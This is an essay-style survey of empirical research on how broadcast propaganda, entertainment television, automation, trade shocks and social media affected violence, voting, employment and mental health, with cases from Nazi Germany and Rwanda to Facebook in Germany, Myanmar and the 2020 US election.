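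Goebbels arranged the mass production of a cheap receiver, and the share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938. Germany no longer had free elections, so Adena and colleagues used the number of antisemitic letters that people in each town sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938 as a sign of what listeners thought. They also used the number of Jews deported before 1942, when most deportations began with a denunciation by a neighbour or another local person.

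A signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between towns) went with 22% more letters and 21% more deportations. The effect was about three times the average in towns whose people had massacred Jews during the Black Death. In towns that had Jewish residents in the fourteenth century but no massacre, a stronger signal went with 45% fewer letters and 28% fewer deportations.

This reversal helps show how the propaganda worked. Broadcasts can encourage violence by changing what people believe, or by letting those who are already hostile know that nobody will punish them. If the broadcasts had only done the second, they would have had little effect in a tolerant town, but they should not have reduced hostility there. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who recognized the broadcasts as lies came to trust the regime less, and some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

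However, the average town sent fewer than two letters in the whole period. The deportation figures also depend on how many Jews had already fled, so they are a less reliable guide to local opinion. From 1942 deportation was a systematic national policy, and living in a tolerant town gave Jews little protection from being murdered by the Nazis.

Some of the beliefs that the Nazis taught lasted sixty years after their fall. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth 2015) found that Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s had much more negative views of Jews than people born earlier or later. The data came from national surveys in 1996 and 2006, which asked, for example, whether Jews exploited their status as victims for financial gain (Voigtländer and Voth, *Taught to hate*). Old age cannot explain the result, because people born before 1920 were less antisemitic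 than those born in the following two decades.

Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools probably did more of this damage than radio or cinema. Children could ignore a broadcast more easily than a teacher, and they had fewer existing beliefs than adults with which to resist either. Schooling, like radio, had the greatest effect where prejudice was already common, in this case districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. The damage lasted a lifetime and possibly longer. According to History News Network, younger people in the same areas were also more antisemitic than the areas' earlier history would predict, perhaps because their parents and grandparents had passed on what they learned.

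### Hate radio in Rwanda

About a tenth of Rwandans were Tutsi in 1991, and most of the rest were Hutu. In 1990 an army of Tutsi exiles invaded from Uganda, starting a civil war. Hutu extremists with close ties to the government launched a private radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in July 1993. With its popular music, phone-in shows and gossip, it soon became the country's favourite. Its presenters also told listeners that the Tutsis were plotting to seize power.

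On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, and extremists took over the government. Soldiers, militias and civilians then killed at least 500,000 Tutsis in about a hundred days, until the rebel army defeated them. The radio station RTLM broadcast throughout. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged Hutus to kill them and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. They sometimes read out targets' names and locations.

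Rwanda's hills allowed a better test than was possible in Germany because they blocked the signal from RTLM's two transmitters to some villages but not to others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) mapped the signal in 90-metre squares and compared 1,065 villages with others in the same commune, or local district. He measured participation by counting the people in each village whom community courts later prosecuted.

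Full coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no coverage. Since most of the country had a poor signal or none, the total effect was much smaller. The estimates imply that RTLM caused about 10% of participation, or some 51,000 people, as follows:

| | Militias and other organized groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| People prosecuted | 77,000 | 433,000 |
| Share due to RTLM | 29% | 6.5% |
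| Due to reception in the same village | 6,000 | 28,000 |
| Due to reception in nearby villages | 16,000 | None found |

Militia violence spread to villages within about ten kilometres of those with reception. Killers described reinforcements arriving from neighbouring hills, sometimes by vehicle, and pushing local men to join in. For each militia member the station mobilized directly, nearly three others joined nearby. By the simple calculation used earlier for the witch trials, each recruit would have led to about 0.7 more on average.

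The station had more influence where people had less schooling. Its effect was roughly half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. One possible reason is that people who could read had access to newspapers, some of them independent. Literacy seems to have mattered more than what schools taught under the old regime, a version of history hostile to Tutsis that might have made people more receptive to the broadcasts.

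Two checks make it unlikely that the result comes from differences in terrain or in how the courts prosecuted. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, was not linked to prosecutions. In a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, especially sons. The survey did not record which deaths were killings, but it did not depend on whom the courts chose to prosecute.

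### Did the broadcasts drive the genocide?

The political scientist Scott Straus disagrees with the many journalists and officials who have described RTLM as the main force behind the killing. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in prisons across Rwanda. About 85% of those who answered a question about radio said that it had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after local officials, other influential people or groups of violent men approached them in person.

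The timing of the broadcasts also counts against the popular view. Straus notes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that most of the killing happened in April, while the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. Only 34 transcripts were available, and 11 were undated, so earlier broadcasts may have been worse than the records suggest.

Straus also found a poor match between the places the station probably reached and the places where the killing started earliest. That comparison is less reliable, because he had no exact information on RTLM's range. A witness at the trial of its founders said the transmitter on Mount Muhe in the west was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. The government records that Yanagizawa-Drott used list the Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. Violence did start early in parts of the north-west, but the extremists' political base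 was also there.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott are closer on the size of the effect than they first appear. Straus calls radio's impact "marginal but real", and about 15% of the perpetrators who answered said it had led them to take part. Those who said so tended to have committed more violence than the others and were more often leaders. Both this and Yanagizawa-Drott's spillovers fit a pattern in which broadcasts encourage a few committed men, who then recruit their neighbours face to face.

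Another objection is that a village could receive a signal without anyone there listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that Africans in comparable rural areas carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then came down and told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households had a radio, but according to Yanagizawa-Drott's map, only about 20% of people could receive RTLM at home.

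If people in villages without a signal heard RTLM's broadcasts anyway, villages with and without a signal differed less in exposure than the coverage map suggests. That would usually make the measured effect smaller than the true one, so it does not explain why an effect was found. It does make any precise estimate, including 10%, less reliable.

Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, also tested whether radio coverage helps to predict where participation was highest. Given two random villages, the statistical model identified the one with more participation 64.4% of the time with radio coverage included and 64.5% without it. This is good evidence that radio coverage would not have helped to identify the villages in most danger. It is weaker evidence about cause, because a factor responsible for a tenth of the violence can easily fail to improve predictions when villages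 differ much more for other reasons.

Comparisons between villages cannot settle how much the wider situation mattered. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) makes this point about Straus's argument that the broadcasts had force only because of the violence around them. All of Rwanda was at war and under a government that wanted the Tutsis dead, so nobody can observe the effect of the same broadcasts in a peaceful Rwanda. Nor can anyone know whether the organizers would have used Radio Rwanda if RTLM had not existed.

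Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam RTLM. United States officials declined, citing free speech, Rwanda's sovereignty and a cost of about $4 million. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which is a guess, the broadcasts led to roughly 50,000 deaths. But jamming that began in mid-May would have come after most of the killing.

### Radio under the next government

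The rebels who ended the genocide have governed Rwanda ever since, and President Paul Kagame's government has used Radio Rwanda to promote a single national identity. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) tested the effects of these broadcasts on 438 people in 52 villages, again comparing places that had reception with places where hills blocked the signal. They controlled for earlier RTLM coverage and the number of genocide prosecutions.

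The government forbids asking people directly about ethnicity, so Blouin and Mukand used a memory test. They showed people pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each with a neutral statement, and later asked who had said what. Someone who often confuses two Hutu with each other, but seldom confuses a Hutu with a Tutsi, is probably sorting them by ethnicity. People in villages with reception were 10–13 percentage points less likely to sort the men this way.

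They were also about 16 points more likely to choose a partner from the other group for a shared task. In a game where players privately decided how much money to entrust to someone else, they offered 47% more to people from the other group. Their trust in their own group was no different, so the broadcasts do not seem to have made them more trusting in general.

Rwandans have good reason to hide ethnic hostility. The law against "genocide ideology" is vague, informers operate in the villages, and people the authorities suspect of prejudice can lose access to services or go to prison. Blouin and Mukand therefore compared private offers with public ones. People in villages without reception were over 25% more generous in public, which suggests that they were hiding their real attitudes, while public and private offers were almost the same in villages with reception.

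This is fairly good evidence that the broadcasts changed private attitudes, though participants may not have fully believed their answers were private. It does not show whether the change would last under a freer press or a new government. A state that can use a broadcasting monopoly to reduce ethnic hostility could also use it to increase hostility again.

### Father Coughlin

Radio also spread extremism in the United States in the 1930s. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, first supported Franklin Roosevelt and then turned against him. His broadcasts mixed attacks on bankers with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism, and attracted 30 million listeners a week.

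Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, found that exposure to Coughlin lowered Roosevelt's vote share in the 1936 presidential election. Like the researchers in Rwanda, Wang used differences in reception caused by terrain. One standard deviation more exposure lowered Roosevelt's share by about two percentage points, according to *Tianyi Wang*, a sciencenews.dk profile of the economist. Roosevelt still won 61% of the vote and all but two states, and Coughlin's preferred candidate won less than 2%.

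Some effects outlasted the broadcasts. Wang found that after Coughlin left the air, Roosevelt continued to do worse in places that had been more exposed to the broadcasts. Those places were also more likely to have branches of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and people there bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. These harms did not lead to a larger movement that could take power.

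Broadcasters and the Church did much to end Coughlin's career. CBS dropped him in 1931, and he then bought time on individual stations. After the November 1938 pogroms in Germany, he blamed Jews for their own persecution, and some stations refused his speeches. In 1939 the industry restricted the sale of airtime to controversial speakers, and he went off the air in 1940. In 1942 his archbishop ordered him to stop all political activity.

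### The Martian invasion

On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, partly in the form of news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported the next day that terrified listeners had fled their homes across the country. The story became a standard example of how easily radio could cause mass panic.

The panic was much smaller than the headlines suggested. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only about 2% said they were listening to the play. Some people were frightened, and some called the police or the newspapers, but nobody has confirmed any deaths. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow blame the exaggeration partly on newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio and had a reason to make it look irresponsible.

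The social psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated in 1940 that the broadcast had frightened about a million listeners. His figure is probably too high, because it relied on a poll taken six weeks later, after weeks of newspaper stories about the panic. Whatever the true number, the fear ended within hours, because people could turn to another station or call a neighbour. Nothing in the broadcast gave them a reason to hurt anyone, and officials quickly confirmed that there was no invasion.

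### Berlusconi's television

A longer-lasting case began in Italy in the early 1980s, when the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a network of private television channels. The broadcasts were not political at first. The channels showed mostly films, soap operas, cartoons and game shows, and had no national news programmes until 1991. In 1994 Berlusconi founded a party and became prime minister.

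Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied the uneven spread of Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019). Places that received the network before 1985 gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994 than similar places that received it later. The difference persisted through five elections, up to 2008. By then nearly everybody in Italy had been able to watch the channels for about twenty years, so early exposure must have had a lasting effect.

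The effect was strongest among people who were children or older adults when the channels arrived, the two groups that watched the most television. The children later did worse on tests of reading and arithmetic and took less part in civic life. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language. Older viewers seem to have kept watching the channels and so seen their favourable news coverage of him in the 1990s. Danning considers this kind of evidence stronger than that from Rwanda, because surveys showed who was actually watching.

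Berlusconi held office three times, and for much of that time he owned the largest private channels while his governments had influence over the public ones. But he lost the 1996 election, and he left office in 2006 after losing by about 25,000 votes. The magistrates he often attacked continued to prosecute him. His television channels may have made Italian politics worse for a generation, but voters could still remove him.

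### Why the damage differed

On these estimates, neither Hitler's first five weeks on the air nor Coughlin's years of broadcasting moved more than a few per cent of the vote. How many people a broadcaster persuaded therefore cannot explain why one country fell under a dictatorship and the other re-elected Roosevelt. The circumstances around the broadcasts differed much more:

| Case | Who controlled the broadcasts | Rival voices on the air | What the government did |
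|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930 | The elected government | Most parties, but no Nazis or Communists | Defended the republic |
| Germany, from 1933 | The Nazis | None in Germany | Organized persecution, then mass murder |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Extremists allied with the government | Foreign and rebel stations | Organized the killing |
| United States, 1930s | Many private stations | Roosevelt and many others | Did not support Coughlin |
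| Italy, 1994–2011 | Berlusconi, and the state's public channels | Opposition parties and journalists | Left office after losing elections |

Prior hatred made propaganda more effective in both Germany and Rwanda, but it was not enough to cause mass violence. Antisemitism was common in the United States in the 1930s, and some of Coughlin's followers in the Christian Front attacked Jews in New York and Boston. Local police did not always stop them, but in 1940 the FBI arrested 17 men linked to the group on charges of plotting to overthrow the government. The jury convicted none of them, but the arrests damaged the movement. In Rwanda, by contrast, a man who heard a call to kill could expect officials to help him, and might fear for his own life if he refused.

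Control of the transmitters also mattered, and it usually depended on licensing. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so governments had to decide who could broadcast. This made broadcasting easier for them to control than printed propaganda, which anyone with a press could produce in secret. The United States licensed many private owners and, from 1927, required a station that gave time to one candidate to offer the same to rivals. Britain gave the BBC a monopoly under a royal charter, with a duty to serve the public and some independence from ministers.

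These rules could keep extremists off the air, but they could also exclude critics who deserved a hearing. Winston Churchill complained that the BBC had kept him from broadcasting his views on India in the 1930s. In Weimar Germany, excluding the Nazis probably cost them votes, and Adena and colleagues conclude that limits on extremist speech can help protect a young democracy. But the republic made the mistake of putting the stations under a single ministry, which helped the government get its message out for a few months and then let Hitler take over every station in the country at once.

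Italian law failed in a different way. In 1976 the constitutional court allowed private stations to broadcast, but only locally. Berlusconi got round this by sending the same tapes to stations all over the country to show at the same time. When judges in three regions stopped the broadcasts in 1984, Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, a friend of Berlusconi's, issued a decree to restore them. Parliament accepted the network permanently in 1990, by which time millions of viewers would have objected to losing it.

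After the war, the occupying powers in West Germany tried to make another government takeover of broadcasting harder. They set up regional public broadcasters outside the central government's control, with supervisory councils that included churches, trade unions and other groups as well as politicians. In 1960 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer founded a television company under federal control. The constitutional court ruled against it the following year, before it had broadcast any programmes.

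## Workers and towns after automation and trade shocks, 1920 to 2025

In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. It needed so many people because operators connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all the operators were young, white, American-born women. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed dial telephones and mechanical switches across more than half of the American network, and callers began to connect their own calls.

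When a job disappears, the people who hold it may suffer, as may the young people who would have taken it up later, or the whole town. Historians rarely have the records to separate these losses for the hand-spinners or the weavers, but they do for the telephone operators and for the American factory workers who faced a surge of Chinese imports after 2000.

### The telephone operators

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that switched to dial telephone service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. The study focused on more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Cities usually switched all at once, and the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%. The lost jobs were nearly 2% of all jobs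 held by young white American-born women in those cities.

Women usually changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross traced them using family trees from a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial service with operators elsewhere, and compared both groups with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. In cities without dial service, about a quarter of operators still did the job ten years later, and the arrival of dial service cut that share by 8 percentage points. Operators over 25 were the most likely to have made a career of it, and their chance of having any paid work a decade later fell by about 7 points. Operators who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

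Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. Among white American-born women aged 16 to 25, the share in work barely changed after the switch. For every 1,000 who had jobs, there were about 15 fewer operators, 8 more restaurant workers, 5 more typists and secretaries, and 1 more beautician. Teenagers tended to go into restaurants, so the occupations of workers aged 16 to 20 paid about 2% less on average.

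Both findings can be true because they describe different women. An operator who was 28 when her exchange closed was 38 a decade later, and no longer counted in the figures for young women. The 18-year-olds counted by then had never learned to work a switchboard, so they had no such skill to lose. High turnover also limited the damage, since most operators would have left within ten years anyway. A city's youth employment could therefore be strong while some of its former operators were out of work.

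The evidence on the younger women is less precise. The estimated change in their employment rate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.7 points, so some fall in employment remains possible. The growth of other occupations does not rule this out, because it is measured in shares of working women, and the other shares rise automatically when the operators' share falls. But secretarial and restaurant work grew far more than they would have if the missing operators had spread evenly across all occupations. Most of the extra secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. This suggests that employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired.

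### The China shock

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3% in 1991 to nearly 18% in 2015. Its exports put many American factories out of business, especially those making clothes, furniture and other labour-intensive goods. This was a trade shock rather than a technological one, but it is useful here because economists have followed its effects for two decades.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared American commuting zones (groups of counties where most people both live and work) that had specialized in the goods China began to export with zones that had not. Because American demand could also have changed for reasons unrelated to China, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as an instrument. If China also began selling a product in large amounts to Germany, Japan and Australia, its factories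 had probably become better at making it.

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the damage was still there in 2019. Autor and colleagues estimate that this competition lowered the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the actual decline. Most of this loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate. Incomes per person also stayed lower in the exposed areas, and government payments offset little of the difference.

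MIT's *Q&A* with Autor puts the losses by 2011 at 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs in total. These national totals are less certain than the differences between zones. *You Autor Know*, from the Washington think tank AEI, objects that the research shows how some areas fared relative to others, and that readers have mistaken this for the overall effect of trade with China. Comparisons between places miss effects that all of them share, such as cheaper goods. Autor and colleagues accept that the country probably gained slightly overall. But they calculate that a substantial number of zones ended up with lower real incomes, even with a high estimate of the savings to shoppers.

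### A town can recover without its workers

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used payroll records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table compares outcomes in a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average with those in an average zone.

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | −8 | −14 |
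| Other jobs, per 1,000 | +5 | +35 |
| All jobs, per 1,000 | −3 | +21 |
| Share of working-age people in work | −1.4 points | about −1 point |

By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs than other places, yet a smaller share of their people seemed to be working. Both can be true because their populations had also grown faster. For example, if 750 of a zone's 1,000 working-age people have jobs, adding 21 jobs and 40 working-age people lowers the employment rate from 75% to about 74%. But the 2019 gap in the employment rate is not statistically significant, so it may have closed by then.

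The population growth is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which found that exposed zones had lost some foreign-born residents and some younger adults. Both studies found that few long-standing workers left, but how the exposed places regained people is less certain than it appears from the jobs figures.

The new jobs were mostly in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. Women took almost three-quarters of the net increase, and graduates took more than 95%. Many of the new workers were immigrants in their first American job or people who had been children in 2000. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs in the lowest third of earnings and 6% in the highest third. Native-born white and Black workers without a degree bore almost all the net losses.

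Few factory workers moved into the growing industries. Of every 14 manufacturing jobs that an exposed zone lost, only about 2 were lost because workers switched to other jobs nearby. As in English bootmaking, manufacturing there shrank mainly because fewer young people entered it.

Among people who already worked in manufacturing in 2000, the employment rate in 2010 was almost 1 percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Most of that gap had closed by 2019. But workers who started in the lower or middle part of the pay scale were less likely to have moved up to the top third, and Autor and colleagues conclude that the group as a whole never fully recovered its lost earnings. These averages cover all factory workers in exposed zones, including many who kept their jobs, so those whose factories closed must have lost considerably more.

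The losses also reached people who had never worked in a factory. Studies of the years up to 2007 linked Chinese competition to lower local tax revenues, poorer public services, more children in poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol. Each of these could make a place less attractive to employers or its children less employable, and so cause further losses. The return of jobs after 2010 is evidence that recovery eventually outweighed these effects, at least in employment. Nobody yet knows how the children who grew up in these places will fare over their lives.

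### From lost jobs to votes

A recovery that mostly benefits people other than those who were harmed may do little to ease a town's political discontent. By 2019, each standard deviation of trade exposure had lowered by about 6% the odds that a local worker was a native-born white man without a degree. Autor and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many such men felt that trade had taken away their traditional place in the labour market.

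A 2020 study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi covered American elections from 2000 to 2016. Places with more Chinese competition became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if most residents were white, and liberal Democrats if most were not. Moderates lost ground in both. The same economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect was enough to decide the result, and many other influences of that size could equally have done so.

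Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found a similar pattern in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which Leave won by just under four percentage points. Leave's share of the vote was almost two points higher for each standard deviation increase in a region's exposure to Chinese imports.

The effect of industrial robots on the number of jobs is less clear. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, a study of Norwegian workers, cites estimates that each robot eliminated about three jobs in the United States and two manufacturing jobs in Germany, where growth in services made up for the loss. It also cites an estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate in European regions by 0.16–0.20 percentage points. But *Does robotization affect job quality?* found no significant effect on employment rates in European regions between 1995 and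 2005.

Robots may affect votes even where they leave total employment unchanged, because the people who lose factory work are often not the ones who get the new service jobs. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that those more exposed to automation gave radical right parties more support. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop. The researchers therefore estimated what work a person with the same characteristics would probably have done before automation, and combined this with how easily machines could do that work and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

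In a 2019 working paper, Anelli and colleagues used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument and found a similar result. People with greater exposure were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

The method's main weakness is that it measures predicted exposure rather than actual job loss. People whose background would once have led them into factory work may also differ from other voters in ways unrelated to robots. The result held after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and exposure to trade. Adjusting for hostility to immigrants could hide part of the effect, since losing work may itself make some people more hostile to them.

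It is also unclear why such voters turned to the right, when many displaced workers in the 1830s and 1840s joined movements for the vote or for shorter hours. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions is part of the reason, but his team was still collecting data to test this. He also says automation is only one of several causes of the radical right's rise.

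### What helped people and places recover

Young women who might once have become telephone operators depended on growth in other jobs they could easily learn. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after the exchanges switched to dial. Their employment also seems to have recovered less in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men. The China shock similarly did more lasting harm in areas with few graduates or a narrow range of industries. American coal districts often had both problems, and their employment rates were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

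Age mattered mainly because older workers had more experience in their trade to lose. A teenager in 1930 could become a typist instead of a telephone operator and lose almost nothing, while a 35-year-old operator had to give up years of experience and start again. But being young did little for the daughters of the hand-spinners, because they had no growing trade to enter. It would also have helped the teenagers of 1930 much less if machines had taken over typing and restaurant work at the same time, as AI could do with several office jobs.

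Displaced workers can also look for work elsewhere. Telephone operators in cities that switched to dial were somewhat more likely than others to move away. Among factory workers exposed to the trade shock, the share who had found work in another commuting zone by 2019 was 1.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Autor and colleagues suggest that some workers may have lacked the money to move or wanted to stay near their families, and that falling house prices made it cheaper to stay.

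Another possible reason is that the shock hit many similar towns at once. An operator who lost her job in Lawrence could have looked for the same work in Lowell, where it lasted another fourteen years. But a furniture worker in North Carolina would have found other furniture towns facing the same imports. The payroll records cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, but they show that fewer workers moved into exposed zones from elsewhere. That fits the idea that workers in one declining town had less reason to move to another.

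Automation may leave governments more money to repair the damage than import competition does. Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University, argues that firms adopting robots tend to be successful, so governments could in principle tax them to help struggling regions. Imports, by contrast, led to the decline of whole industrial districts. Whether the money reaches displaced workers depends on politics, and voters who want help may support parties that offer something else, such as tariffs, which recent studies suggest have done little to reduce local joblessness.

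In an interview about the 2021 paper, Hanson proposed more generous unemployment insurance or wage subsidies in places that suffer a shock, along with training suited to local employers. Economists have hardly tested whether such policies work against trade shocks. Help for a whole town would reach the former factory workers who had stayed, but also the newcomers who had taken most of the new jobs.

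## Social media since 2005: polarization, violence and mental health

Factory towns turned towards populist parties during the same years that most people in them got a smartphone. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, and by 2021 more than half of the world's population had a social media account. This transition is only about twenty years old, so nobody can yet say which of its harms will outlast it. The best studies cover periods of a few weeks to about ten years.

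### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and watch videos on a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, when 3G reached some regions earlier than others. Over the decade, another 39% of people in the average region gained access, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. Frequent lightning strikes make networks more expensive to run and so slow their expansion, and using lightning as an instrument gave similar results. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves, did not change.

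Whether this loss of confidence was a harm depends on the government. Confidence fell only where the state did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the state controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, it rose. Actual corruption scandals also changed people's minds more in regions with 3G. Some of the lost trust was therefore unearned, and the phones helped voters correct a mistake, as Harari thinks a free press does.

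The election results are harder to explain this way. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies, where access rose from 37% to 90% of people in the average region. This increase reduced governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, but other opposition parties gained nothing, although voters angry about corruption could have chosen them too. Populists also lost votes from wider access once they were in government, so it is an unreliable route to lasting power as long as elections stay free.

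### Attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. For *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) collected records of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from damage to refugees' homes to arson and assault, over 111 weeks. They measured the attention refugees got each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased most in municipalities with many Facebook users.

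People in those places might have reacted more strongly to the news even without Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when Facebook had a major outage, and the link between posts and attacks disappeared. It also disappeared in municipalities where the internet connection failed. They found a similar pattern when they measured Facebook use by counting followers of Nutella's page, who had no particular reason to support the AfD.

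The evidence from Facebook outages is stronger than the evidence from local internet failures. Facebook had major outages in nine of the 111 weeks, and at the average rate about 270 attacks would have happened in those nine weeks. The summary statistics imply only about 300 local failures, each lasting a week in one municipality. At the average rate, about two attacks in total would have happened in those places during the failures.

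Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread hostility that had other sources, much as Nazi radio had its greatest effect in towns with a history of antisemitism.

### Myanmar

Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar may have been far more serious, but it is much harder to measure. In 2013 a SIM card there could cost more than $200. New competition cut the price to about $1.50, and within five years the country had nearly 20 million Facebook users. In August 2017, after militants from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, attacked police posts, the army began killing Rohingya civilians and burning their villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

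The mission's report of September 2018 described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", in a country where most users equated it with the internet. The report called the company's response slow and ineffective. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. Facebook removed the army's commander-in-chief from the platform in August 2018, a year after the killings began, and later accepted that it had not done enough.

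The mission could not say how much of the violence was due to Facebook, and it asked for an independent investigation. It had no equivalent of the radio reception map that made it possible to estimate the effect of hate radio in Rwanda. The army had also driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before anyone in the country could go online. Soldiers in 2017 could have followed orders without having read anything on Facebook. The posts may have mattered more in persuading the rest of the population to accept what the army did.

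The damage remains even though Facebook has changed its rules. About a million Rohingya still live in camps in Bangladesh, and children born there have no citizenship.

### Mental health at American colleges

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Many other things changed in that decade, so the trend alone is weak evidence about the effects of social media. Facebook's first two and a half years provide a better test, because the company opened the site to one group of colleges after another.

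Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health. Its arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, or about 22% of the effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect grew with time on the site, at least over the two and a half years the researchers could observe. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

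The likely reason is that students compared themselves with others. The harm was greatest for students who might feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students also believed that others drank more, which fits the party photographs they were seeing. Their beliefs about others' drug use did not change.

Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they call the assumptions behind this relatively strong. One assumption is that the early effect lasted. It may have weakened as students learned to take other people's photographs less seriously. It may also have grown, because Facebook in 2005 was much simpler than any platform students use now, and later features and rival apps may have led students to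 compare themselves with others more harmfully.

### The 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 American presidential election, academics worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to change what tens of thousands of volunteers saw. Meta could not block publication of the results. In the largest test of quitting, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some people $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others $25 to stay off for one week (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed people less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes two more experiments, both led by Andrew Guess.

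| Change | People in the study | Length | Effect on polarization | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting the platform | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero | Less political activity online |
| A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | None found | Less uncivil content |
| Newest posts first, with no ranking by algorithm | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None found | Much less time on the platforms |
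| No reshared posts | 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None found | Less knowledge of the news |

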